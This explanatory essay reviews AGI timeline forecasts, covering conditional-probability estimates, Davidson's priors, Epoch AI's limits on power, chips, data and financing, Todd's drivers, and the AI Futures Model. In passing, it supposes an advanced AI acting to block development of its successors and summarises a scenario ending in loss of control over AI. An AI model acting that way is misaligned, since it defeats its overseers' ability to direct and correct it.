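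| Wafers needed | Chance of making them | Power needed (GW) | Chance of supplying it | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 99% | Under 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 million | 90% | 10 | 95% | 86% |
| 10 million | 50% | 100 | 67% | 34% |
| 100 million | 10% | 1,000 | 33% | 3% |
| 1 billion | 5% | 10,000 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Over 1 billion | 2% | Over 10,000 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

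The last column averages 46%. Nvidia's AI chips took roughly 20,000 wafers a year in early 2023, when the world made about 2 million wafers of the most advanced kind. If chips last five years, the 10-million-wafer scenario requires 2 million wafers a year, or 36% annual growth for 15 years. The 100-million-wafer scenario requires 58% annual growth. New chip factories take three to five years to build, and the machines that print the finest circuits come from a single company, ASML, which had years of unfilled orders. A thousand gigawatts is about twice what the United States generates.

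### The two estimates against 2026

Nobody can yet measure the hourly cost of a system that does nearly all valuable work, but the trends behind the 16% can be compared with later figures. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar improves 1.5-fold a year, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used 1.27-fold. Over 15 years, the higher rate gives an improvement of about 440-fold instead of 38-fold. Moving every hardware case in the grid up by a factor of ten raises the 16% to about 26%.

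Better algorithms could matter more. The grid contains a range of guesses about how much computation AGI will need in 2043, but it doesn't model how fast that requirement falls, which Sanders later said it should have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that efficiency improves twofold to sixfold a year. Even twofold gains would cut the requirement by a factor of about a thousand in ten years. These gains are for training, however, and only partly carry over to inference. Developers have also been making models reason for longer before they answer, which raises the cost of each task. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this, estimating that a system making a thousand calls a second to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could cost more than $100,000 an hour.

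Investment has grown much faster than the paper's harder scenarios require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described the 50% annual growth of Nvidia's data center revenue as blistering and predicted that growth in spending would slow. Genewein and colleagues now estimate that spending on compute grows 2.5-fold a year. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic was spending on computing and infrastructure at about 90 times its 2023 rate in the third quarter of 2026. One company's spending is a poor measure of world wafer production, and part of the money pays for higher prices. But at 2.5-fold a year, spending grows almost 16-fold in three years. If wafers for AI chips had grown half that much, output would be near 160,000 a year, most of the way to the 200,000 that the million-wafer scenario requires by 2038. The 90% estimate for that scenario now looks cautious. The estimates for 100 million wafers and above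 are still untested, because they depend on whether chip factories and power plants can keep up such growth for another decade.

### Regulation, war, pandemics and depression

Few AGI forecasts assign separate probabilities to the possible interruptions. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected that if transformative AGI arrived by 2043, it would be in the last five years of that period, so a delay of a few years could push it past 2043. They advised anyone who expects it within five or ten years to use much lower probabilities for these interruptions.

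Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give regulation a 30% chance of causing a decisive delay. Governments and societies have held back other technologies that worked, including nuclear power, human cloning and the editing of human embryos. AI that threatened jobs and national security would give them stronger reasons to act. The 30% is a guess with no calculation behind it, as is the 10% chance of a delay caused by AI. That delay could happen if an advanced but expensive system warned people to stop, or acted to prevent the development of its successors.

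Six superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given a median of 14% for a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. At a constant rate, that becomes 36% over 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders leaned toward about 30% for a Taiwan war and 10% for a global war, then raised their estimate because a country close to AGI would give its rivals a reason to attack. They settled on a 40% chance of severe war and a 75% chance that such a war would delay AGI past the deadline, for a 30% chance of both. Most of the risk comes from dependence on TSMC, a company based in Taiwan that manufactured all the advanced AI chips they considered. Moving a chip design to another manufacturer takes years.

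A pandemic on the scale of the 1918 influenza has about a 1% chance of occurring each year, or 18% by 2043. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave natural pandemics a 5% chance of causing a decisive delay, since many would end quickly or be countered by good vaccines. They gave engineered pandemics another 5%, because the biotechnology that helps make vaccines also helps people make pathogens. They counted one depression that had slowed technology in about 200 years of American history, which implies a 10% chance over 20 years, and assumed that half of such depressions would delay AGI long enough to matter.

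### Are the conditions really conditional?

Many readers objected that the conditions are correlated, so a future that meets one will probably meet others. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had accounted for this by applying the chain rule. Their 46% estimate for chips and power is conditional on a world on its way to AGI, and they would have given a much lower figure otherwise.

The reply is correct about the method, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not apply it consistently. Their probability of a depression in a world on track for AGI is the same 10% they took from history. A critic also noted that if chip production had grown enormously, a smaller share of it would be in Taiwan, and a war there would do less damage. Sanders accepted that they might have relied too much on where factories are now.

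A larger problem is that the conditions on inference cost and chip production overlap. Suppose each future chip rents for $2.50 an hour, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed for the H100, and each wafer yields 50 chips. Running the chips from a hundred million wafers would then cost about $110 trillion a year, or $110 for each of the trillion hours of work. That is far above the $25 limit, so the inference cost condition already excludes the three largest scenarios in the wafer table. The other four average 79%. Replacing the 46% for chip production with 79% raises the overall probability from 0.4% to 0.7%.

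### What the 60% for algorithms covers

One critic asked what would have to happen for the algorithms condition to fail. The answer depends on how much compute the condition assumes, because more compute can make up for a worse algorithm. The 60% probability seems low if it ignores compute, since the critic thought that methods from 2013, given enough compute, might do most of what later ones did. If it takes compute into account, it overlaps with the condition on inference cost.

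Sanders answered that the first condition meant algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with "realistic amounts of time and compute". This clarifies the first condition, but it still overlaps with the condition on inference cost. The inference grid gives a 30% chance that AGI needs the computation of more than a hundred brains, which would cost at least $2.5 million an hour even on chips a hundred times better than the H100. An algorithm that expensive is hardly realistic, so it should already have failed the first condition. Excluding those cases raises the probability of meeting the inference cost condition from 16% to 22%. Together with the correction for wafers, this brings the combined probability to about 1%, more than double the published figure but still far below the judges' range.

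### Ways around a condition

Critics doubted that robots were necessary, because an AI could hire people to do physical work. Sanders replied that AI has not automated nearly all jobs if everybody still goes to work. Critics also doubted that fast learning was necessary, because thousands of copies of an AI could practice at once and share what they learned. Sanders argued that the bottleneck is feedback from the real world, which is slow and expensive however many copies are running. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who disagree with a condition to set it to 100%. Doing so for both robots and learning gives an overall probability of 1.7%.

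Some readers objected to the choice of event to forecast. The contest was about threats to humanity's existence, and a superhuman system could be dangerous however much it cost to run and even without a body. The conditions on inference cost, robots and mass production are largely unnecessary for that event, and multiplying the paper's remaining probabilities gives about 9%. This change of definition affects the estimate more than all the corrections to the arithmetic above.

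AI might also help meet the conditions by designing better chips, robots and algorithms, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected this help to be modest. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal that fueled them, and computers helped design better computers, but growth stayed gradual in both cases. The two also argued that research is limited by how much companies are willing to spend, since millions of clever people already work on other things. Sanders thought he and his critics disagreed mainly about how fast AI would improve itself.

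### The multiple-stage fallacy

The "multiple-stage fallacy" is Yudkowsky's name for the habit of dividing an event into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a tiny one. The method can make almost anything look improbable, including things that later happen. In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, and once he had passed five stages, his chance of passing the sixth was clearly better than 50%.

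Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss this example and say that the mistake can come from overlooking alternative routes or from using probabilities that ignore the earlier stages, and that they avoided both. As a check, they applied the same list to 2100 and got 41%. Their estimates rise to 85% for algorithms, 75% for inference cost, and 99% for chips and power. Fast learning is no longer a condition, because a system invented by 2070 could learn at a human pace and still finish in time. This shows that a list of conditions can produce a high number, and that several of these conditions are necessary only for the 2043 deadline. But the check does not rule out the mistake in the 2043 estimates, and the overlaps described above are instances of it.

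The most damaging criticism was that the list has five entries for events that could slow AI down and none for events that could speed it up. One critic proposed three: an international race like the one to the Moon, scientific breakthroughs by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each had a 5% chance of putting the world back on course for 2043, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 14%. At 1% each, it would still be about 3%. The list's own product is 0.4%, so even one unlikely route that it omits can be more probable than the whole list. The critic conceded that it is harder to put the world back on course than to derail it, because a world that misses the technical conditions may miss them by decades. Sanders agreed that he and Allyn-Feuer had given these possibilities no explicit probability and said it would be very reasonable to assign one.

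### A forecast with no technical conditions

Tom Davidson took the opposite approach in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-Informative Priors over AI Timelines*. He named no technical steps at all. He treated AI research as a long series of attempts, all of which had failed so far, and asked how likely the next ones were to succeed. If the first attempt has a 1 in N chance and n attempts have failed, the chance of success within the next m is:

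P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

Each failure lowers the chance for the next attempt, because it is evidence that the problem is hard. Suppose one year counts as one attempt, the field began in 1956 and N is 300. By 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16 / 379, or about 4%. Davidson also counted attempts by the number of researchers and the amount of compute. Both were growing quickly, so by these counts the years to 2036 would contain a larger share of all attempts. He weighed the different counts and arrived at about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

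Davidson's AGI must do virtually any cognitive task for no more than a human would cost, but it needs no robots. Without the robot condition, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate for 2043 would be 0.7%, less than a tenth of Davidson's figure for 2036. For 2100, their figure is higher, at 41% compared with Davidson's 20%. A list of conditions becomes easier to satisfy with a later deadline, whereas Davidson's formula lowers the probability of AGI in the next year after each year without it.

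Davidson's method avoids the multiple-stage fallacy because it has no stages to multiply. Its weak point is N, which he had to choose by comparing AGI with other ambitious research goals. The formula doesn't include evidence about what AI can already do, and he offered its result as a starting point to be adjusted for that evidence. A breakthrough in robotics or a war over Taiwan would change the result only if it changed the number of researchers or the amount of compute.

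## Whether chips, power, data and money can keep growing

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave chips and power a 46% chance of growing enough by 2043. Epoch AI examined the same supplies over a shorter period in *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (August 2024). The computation used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. Six more years at that rate would raise it from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2 × 10²⁹, and Epoch AI concluded that a run of that size would probably be feasible by 2030. It would use about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4's training run, an increase similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. GPT-2 wrote only rudimentary text in 2019.

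Cotra's earlier Biological Anchors report estimated how much compute a transformative model would need. Epoch AI estimated only how much compute a developer could obtain, and left open whether anyone would pay for it.

### The smallest of four limits

A training run needs electricity, chips and data, and it has to finish in a reasonable time. A developer who runs short of one cannot easily make up for it with more of another, so the smallest limit decides:

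largest run = min(power, chips, data, latency)

Latency is the unavoidable delay while chips calculate and pass results to one another.

| Limit | Supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
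| Latency | Runs of up to about nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

The midpoint of the range for power across several sites, on a logarithmic scale, is 2 × 10²⁹, the same as the overall result. The central estimate for chips is 9 × 10²⁹, so extra electricity would allow a training run about 4.5 times larger before chips ran short. Extra data or faster networks would make no difference. However, the ranges overlap, and usable data could become the tightest limit if it turned out to be near the bottom of its range.

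### Electric power

Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100 chips. With cooling and networking, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts in total. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger but need about 200 times the power, because Epoch assumes that chips will do four times as much work per watt, less precise arithmetic will double that, and the run will last three times as long. That comes to about 6 GW, compared with the roughly 20 GW that all U.S. data centers were using on average at the time of the estimate.

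Few single sites could supply that much, so Epoch AI also considered spreading a training run across sites around the country. If US data center capacity grew 15% a year, it would reach 90 GW by 2030, of which uses other than AI would take 60 GW. The company with the largest share of the remaining 30 GW might devote 8 GW to one run. The sites can be far apart because they need to exchange results only once per batch, the group of examples that a model processes before it updates its parameters. An exchange around an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop takes about a tenth of a second, so 240 million updates would fit in 300 days.

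Epoch AI expected that by 2030, powering a training run would cost about 40% as much as its chips. Companies can build gas and solar plants in under two years, but a new transmission line takes about ten years, and new power plants in the United States had recently waited an average of five years for a grid connection.

So far developers have found the power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, reached about 1.1 GW and the computing power of 700,000 H100s in March 2026. If the record kept doubling at that rate, it would reach 5 GW in early 2028.

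The record for computing power at a single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI. Together, the growth rates of computing power and electrical power imply that compute per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year, compared with the 1.28-fold that the 2024 study assumed. Under construction plans, Meta's Hyperion site would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. If the record then kept doubling every seven months, a single site would have the equivalent of 20 million H100s by mid-2029, the number needed for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

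Analysts disagree about whether power is still the tightest limit. The Stanford MSE435 course page lists power as the current bottleneck, with energy capacity growing 15% a year and chip production 45%. But AI used only about 8% of North American data center capacity at the end of 2023, so AI's share can grow much faster than total capacity for some years. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the United States to add 20 GW a year without a crisis, according to the summary *3 Bottlenecks to AI Compute*. He thinks processors and memory will be the limit by 2030.

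### Chips and memory

In 2024 the shortage was in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy, and in advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit. Packaging plants need specially trained staff and complex equipment from many suppliers. TSMC planned to expand packaging by 60% a year through 2026, and manufacturers had already sold almost all the high-bandwidth memory they would make until then. Silicon wafers were not in short supply, since the H100 chips expected in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC.

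Epoch AI projected that AI chip production would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that new chips would become 44% faster each year. At those rates, the total computing power of the chips made each year would grow 1.9-fold to 2.9-fold annually. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the actual rate since 2024 has been about 2.5-fold a year, in the upper half of that range.

If one company can obtain about a fifth of the world's chips, a run that needs 20 million H100 equivalents requires a world supply of 100 million. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported that the world had more than 15 million by January 2026. If that supply grew 2.5-fold a year, it would reach 100 million in early 2028.

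A fifth may be too high. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including what it used to serve customers. If a company has an eighth of the world's chips and can use half of them for one run, the world would need 320 million chips in total. At the same growth rate, it would have that many around mid-2029, which still meets the 2030 deadline, but by months instead of years.

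Spending on memory and demand for inference could use up those months. Memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, according to Epoch AI posts collected in Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens from finished models appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce those tokens. A company that can sell all the inference it can supply gives up revenue whenever it assigns chips to training.

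### Human text and its substitutes

The results of Hoffmann and colleagues imply roughly 20 tokens per parameter. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a dataset of D tokens can therefore support a run of

C = 6 × (D / 20) × D = 0.3 × D²

Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens of unique text, about 30 times the largest known training set in 2024. By the formula, that is enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, less than the 2030 target. If training compute grows fourfold a year, developers would reach this limit in about five years.

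The stock of text could be as low as 100 trillion tokens if developers use only existing collections of web pages, or as high as 3,000 trillion if they also use private data. Villalobos and colleagues (2024) gave a high-end estimate of 2,000 trillion for the indexed web alone. Because compute grows with the square of the data, a 30-fold range in tokens implies a 900-fold range in training compute. Copyright could also restrict access to books and news, which are a small share of the total but among the highest-quality text.

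Images and video could roughly double the stock of training data. The internet has about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video, and Epoch AI counted each image or second as 22 tokens, a rough guess from a range of 2 to 290. The top of the data range, 20 quadrillion tokens, assumes high estimates for text, images and video, a doubling of all three by 2030, and ten passes through the data left after filtering out 80% as low quality. Even if these assumptions hold, images and video may do little to improve a model's reasoning.

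Synthetic data, which models generate, might remove the limit on training data. It works best where an answer is easier to check than to produce. For example, a developer can have a model write many solutions to a programming problem, run tests on each, and train the next model on those that pass. Reinforcement learning environments extend this to longer tasks. The model attempts tasks in a simulated workplace or program that scores the results automatically, and training reinforces whatever led to a high score.

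The compute needed to generate synthetic training data looks manageable. Epoch AI found earlier that step-by-step reasoning takes about ten times the compute per answer and improves the answers about as much as ten times the training compute would. Generating a training set this way would take roughly as much compute as training the next model on it, so total compute would double. If compute grows fourfold a year, doubling takes six months. Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its estimates, partly because models trained too heavily on their own output can stagnate or get worse.

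Genewein and colleagues now think that developers may overcome a shortage of good data fairly smoothly by training on what models generate when they act in simulations and in the real world. But suitable tasks can also run short. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it focused on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. According to Epoch, expanding post-training further would have required more experiments than OpenAI had time or compute for, or data it did not have. Tasks in mathematics and programming are easy to score automatically. A business strategy is much harder to score, because its success may take years to judge and depend partly on luck.

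### Delays inside a training run

A model processes each batch of data layer by layer, and each layer has to wait for the one before it, so extra chips can't cut the time below a certain minimum. Epoch AI put that minimum at about 110 microseconds per layer for each batch within one server. In a cluster of 300 million H100s, where results have to travel between servers, it would be about 400 microseconds. Larger models have more layers and need more data, so the total delay grows.

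Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a critical size, further increases add little to what the model learns per step. Epoch AI calculated that these delays would limit a nine-month run on the 300-million-chip cluster to 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, 35 times the 2030 target.

Developers could let training runs last longer, but Epoch AI thought they were unlikely to let one exceed a year, because they would want to switch to better algorithms. Training runs had been lengthening by about 20% a year, which added to the growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* warns that this source of growth will end.

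### The runs that companies have chosen

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. This run was ahead of the fourfold trend. Companies may have trained larger models since without publishing the figures. The 2030 target is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Companies could already train larger models than Grok 4. A site with 700,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly five times as much as Grok 4's training used. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4's. Anthropic spends more than the cost of that run on computing and infrastructure in a typical week. Most of the industry's compute goes to serving customers, running experiments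 and training smaller models.

Size alone has also improved models less than developers might have hoped. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' algorithmic improvements. Epoch AI expects OpenAI to have returned to larger training runs with GPT-6. But the size of the largest training run, which the 2024 study used to measure progress in scaling, has become a weaker guide to what the best models can do.

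### Money

Genewein and colleagues give annual growth rates of 1.5-fold for compute per dollar and 2.5-fold for spending. Together these imply 3.75-fold annual growth in training compute, close to the fourfold growth they report for the largest training runs over the past decade. At 3.75-fold a year, the largest runs would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, in about four and a half years. If spending stopped growing, it would take about 15 years. Reaching that level by 2030 therefore requires rising investment, unless companies move a much larger share of their existing compute into one run.

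The computing cluster for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. In 2024, Epoch AI suggested that investors might be convinced to fund it if a model like GPT-5 earned more than $20 billion in its first year. Revenue has since grown very quickly, and by July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

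Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build most of the data centers, was growing about 70% a year, while the cash from their operations was growing about 23%. On those trends, their combined spending would exceed that cash around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle was already spending more than its operations brought in, while Microsoft would not do so until 2028. All five were still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its working life. The Next Web (2026) reported that analysts' estimate of AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

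Growth at this rate now depends on outside investors. The Decoder reported that Alphabet raised $85 billion by issuing shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic obtained far more equipment than it could afford. In November 2025, with annualized revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan. Investors then committed $34.5 billion in loans to a separate company that buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of those loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Other investors lent about $15 billion for five data centers, with partial guarantees from Google.

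Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backed and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it did not. The second rate is higher partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute. That argument is persuasive for the next year or two, since investors made many of these loans before Anthropic's revenue rose to more than $47 billion by May 2026. But the guarantors also depend on the AI boom. Google's parent, Alphabet, is on course to spend more than its operations bring in from early 2027, so a fall in demand for AI could weaken the borrower and the guarantor together.

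AI developers can also sell shares to the public, but even a very large sale would not fund them for long. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, $80 billion would cover Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure for two years. Epoch AI finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, and at that pace the money would last less than a year.

Weak demand is the most obvious reason investors could stop funding growth. AI companies often have to buy capacity before they know how many customers they will have, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) explains. Buying too much shrinks their profit margins, and buying too little loses them customers to rivals. Some in the industry think money is already the tightest limit. The Information called capital the primary bottleneck in an article on a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which rent out AI chips. Such companies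 may find it harder to borrow than a leading developer whose suppliers guarantee its debts.

Capital spending will also become harder to justify as it grows. If it kept growing 70% a year from $730 billion, it would reach about $6 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI puts the world's total pay for labor at about $60 trillion a year, and argues that investing trillions would make sense if AI could effectively substitute for workers. Investors would therefore have to believe that AI could soon do a substantial share of the world's work before they paid for the compute that might make it possible. If progress disappointed them for a few years, they could stop investing before developers had tested whether more compute was enough to build such AI. A comment in the forum discussion *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* predicts that training compute will grow fairly fast until 2029 to 2031,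 and then not much faster than the price-performance of hardware.

### Todd's four drivers

In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd combined the supply estimates with an argument about methods, in an article called *Will we have AGI by 2030?* He named four drivers of progress and expected all of them to continue until 2028:

- Developers were training larger base models, with effective compute growing about 12-fold a year.
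- They were using reinforcement learning to teach those models to reason.
- They were letting models think for longer about each problem.
- They were building agents, which give a model memory and tools so that it can complete tasks with many steps.

The newer drivers had plenty of room to grow. Todd estimated that the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had cost only about $1 million, so the largest companies could spend a thousand times as much. Agents could improve suddenly, because small gains in reliability compound over many steps. Raising an agent's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% raises its chance of completing a 20-step task from about 12% to 82%.

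Todd expected growth to slow between about 2028 and 2032, as training became too expensive and power, chips and new researchers ran short. He concluded that either AI would become good enough by around 2030 to speed up its own development, or progress would slow considerably. He thought the two outcomes were about equally likely, although his estimate varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. On this view, the chance of reaching AGI in any given year is highest while the inputs are growing fastest, so if AGI does not arrive in 2030, forecasters should not assume it will arrive in 2031.

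In October 2026 Todd reviewed the forecasts. All four drivers had continued, and his own predictions had mostly been too low. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It had scored 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters had expected models to complete three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and models had reached that level in April.

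Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed that level by July. Todd attributes his errors partly to assuming that the faster progress since 2024 would slow halfway back to the older trend. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

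The review covers only 18 months, and most of its evidence comes from benchmarks and revenue. It is good evidence that increasing the inputs still makes AI more capable, at least on tasks researchers can score. It cannot show whether the inputs will keep growing after 2028, when Todd expected trouble to begin.

### From larger inputs to AGI

Even if developers can train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, forecasters still have to estimate what it will be able to do. With the exponent that Kaplan and colleagues measured, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 would cut the loss by about 37%. Better algorithms would reduce it further, but nobody yet knows what loss corresponds to AGI.

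Genewein and colleagues expect effective compute to grow about a thousandfold by the end of the decade if current trends continue. They consider two ways this could affect abilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times more effective compute than the last, a thousandfold increase brings only three more steps. If abilities grow in proportion to effective compute, they grow exponentially too. The actual relationship could be anywhere between these two. Genewein and colleagues also think current methods might reach their natural limits by about 2030.

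Falling costs would matter even if the best models stopped improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. This would help meet a condition on inference cost like the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set, but only for work AI can already do at some price.

Todd's strongest counterargument to his own case is that AI cannot yet do the long, vague, context-dependent tasks that make up much of many jobs. Reinforcement learning gets little useful feedback when nobody can quickly tell whether the result is good. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

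## Automating AI research in the AI Futures Model

Todd expected progress after about 2028 to depend on whether AI could speed up its own development. Tom Davidson's 2023 model already included that possibility. In the model, AI takes over more tasks in chip design and algorithm research as effective compute grows, which makes effective compute grow faster. His median estimate for the time from 20% automation of cognitive tasks to full automation was about three years.

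The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, has since built a more detailed forecast of the same kind. The group treats AI that can do AI research as nearly sufficient for AGI. In its forecast, chips and money help determine when such AI arrives, and the AI then discovers whatever else AGI requires.

### From a scenario to a model

The project became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, summarized the plot in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI software is improving 1.5 times as fast by early 2026 as it would if people worked without AI. AI almost fully automates coding in early 2027, and about a year later it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. In one ending, the developers keep racing and lose control of their AI. In the other, they slow down for a few months and switch to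 a safer way of building it.

Most of the team expected events to move more slowly than this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 by the time of publication, and other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s.

In December 2025 the project replaced the scenario's forecasts with a new model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, in large part because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. They date three milestones:

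- An Automated Coder (AC) is AI that the leading AI company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers, if it had to do its coding without one or the other.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI that a company would rely on alone in preference to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

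The project uses TED-AI as its definition of AGI. TED-AI doesn't require robots or wide use in the economy, so it is an easier target than the one Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set. AC and SAR depend on what a company would choose if it had to. Because no company has to make these choices, outsiders may be unable to tell when AI has reached either milestone.

### Coding, taste and the feedback loop

The model's first stage covers coding. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks, and the model adds the work of AI agents to that of human engineers. More coding labor lets researchers run more experiments, but experiments also need compute, so additional coding labor helps less and less if the chip supply stays the same.

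The second stage covers research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. A researcher with better taste makes more progress with the same chips. The AI Futures Model estimates that the best researchers' taste is worth about four times the median researcher's. AI becomes a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) once it can do all the coding and its taste is good enough to make up for the absence of people.

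In the third stage, the AI improves the algorithms that produce its successors. Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. A standard equation, which forecasters borrow from the economist Charles Jones, expresses this:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and its productivity rises in proportion to A, then E does too, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.6, a tenfold improvement in algorithms makes further progress about 1.6 times as fast. If β is 1, the same improvement slows progress to about 0.6 times its earlier rate. Forecasters call the accelerating case a software-only singularity, because it needs no additional chips.

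The AI Futures Model is far more complicated than this equation. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, counted 33 parameters in it when he built the smaller model described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

### Dating the Automated Coder by time horizon

In the model, everything after AC depends on when AC arrives. The December version predicted when AC would arrive using time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. METR measures time horizon with software tasks that take human experts from a second to several hours, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. At a 50% success rate, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

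To get a date from this trend, a forecaster has to decide what time horizon an Automated Coder would have. Kokotajlo first required an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person three years. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that he lowered the requirement to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. He also estimated that the horizon was doubling every four months. At that rate, the lower requirement alone makes the forecast date for AC about six months earlier.

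The authors later called these weaknesses huge and doubted whether any finite time horizon corresponds to AC. The measurements had also become less precise. Understanding AI reported that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had trouble putting an upper limit on the model's ability.

The date depends even more on whether the doublings speed up. If the first takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. If each takes longer than the last, AC could be decades away. One parameter controls this, and Kwa found that changing it could move AC from 2028 to 2049. No other quantity in the forecast has been shown to affect the date as much, and the data so far cannot determine its value.

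### Dating it by uplift

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, introduced a method they prefer. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the authors extrapolate the excess over 1:

uplift after t months = 1 + (uplift today − 1) × 2^(t / d)

Here d is the number of months the excess takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. On these estimates, the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028 for AC.

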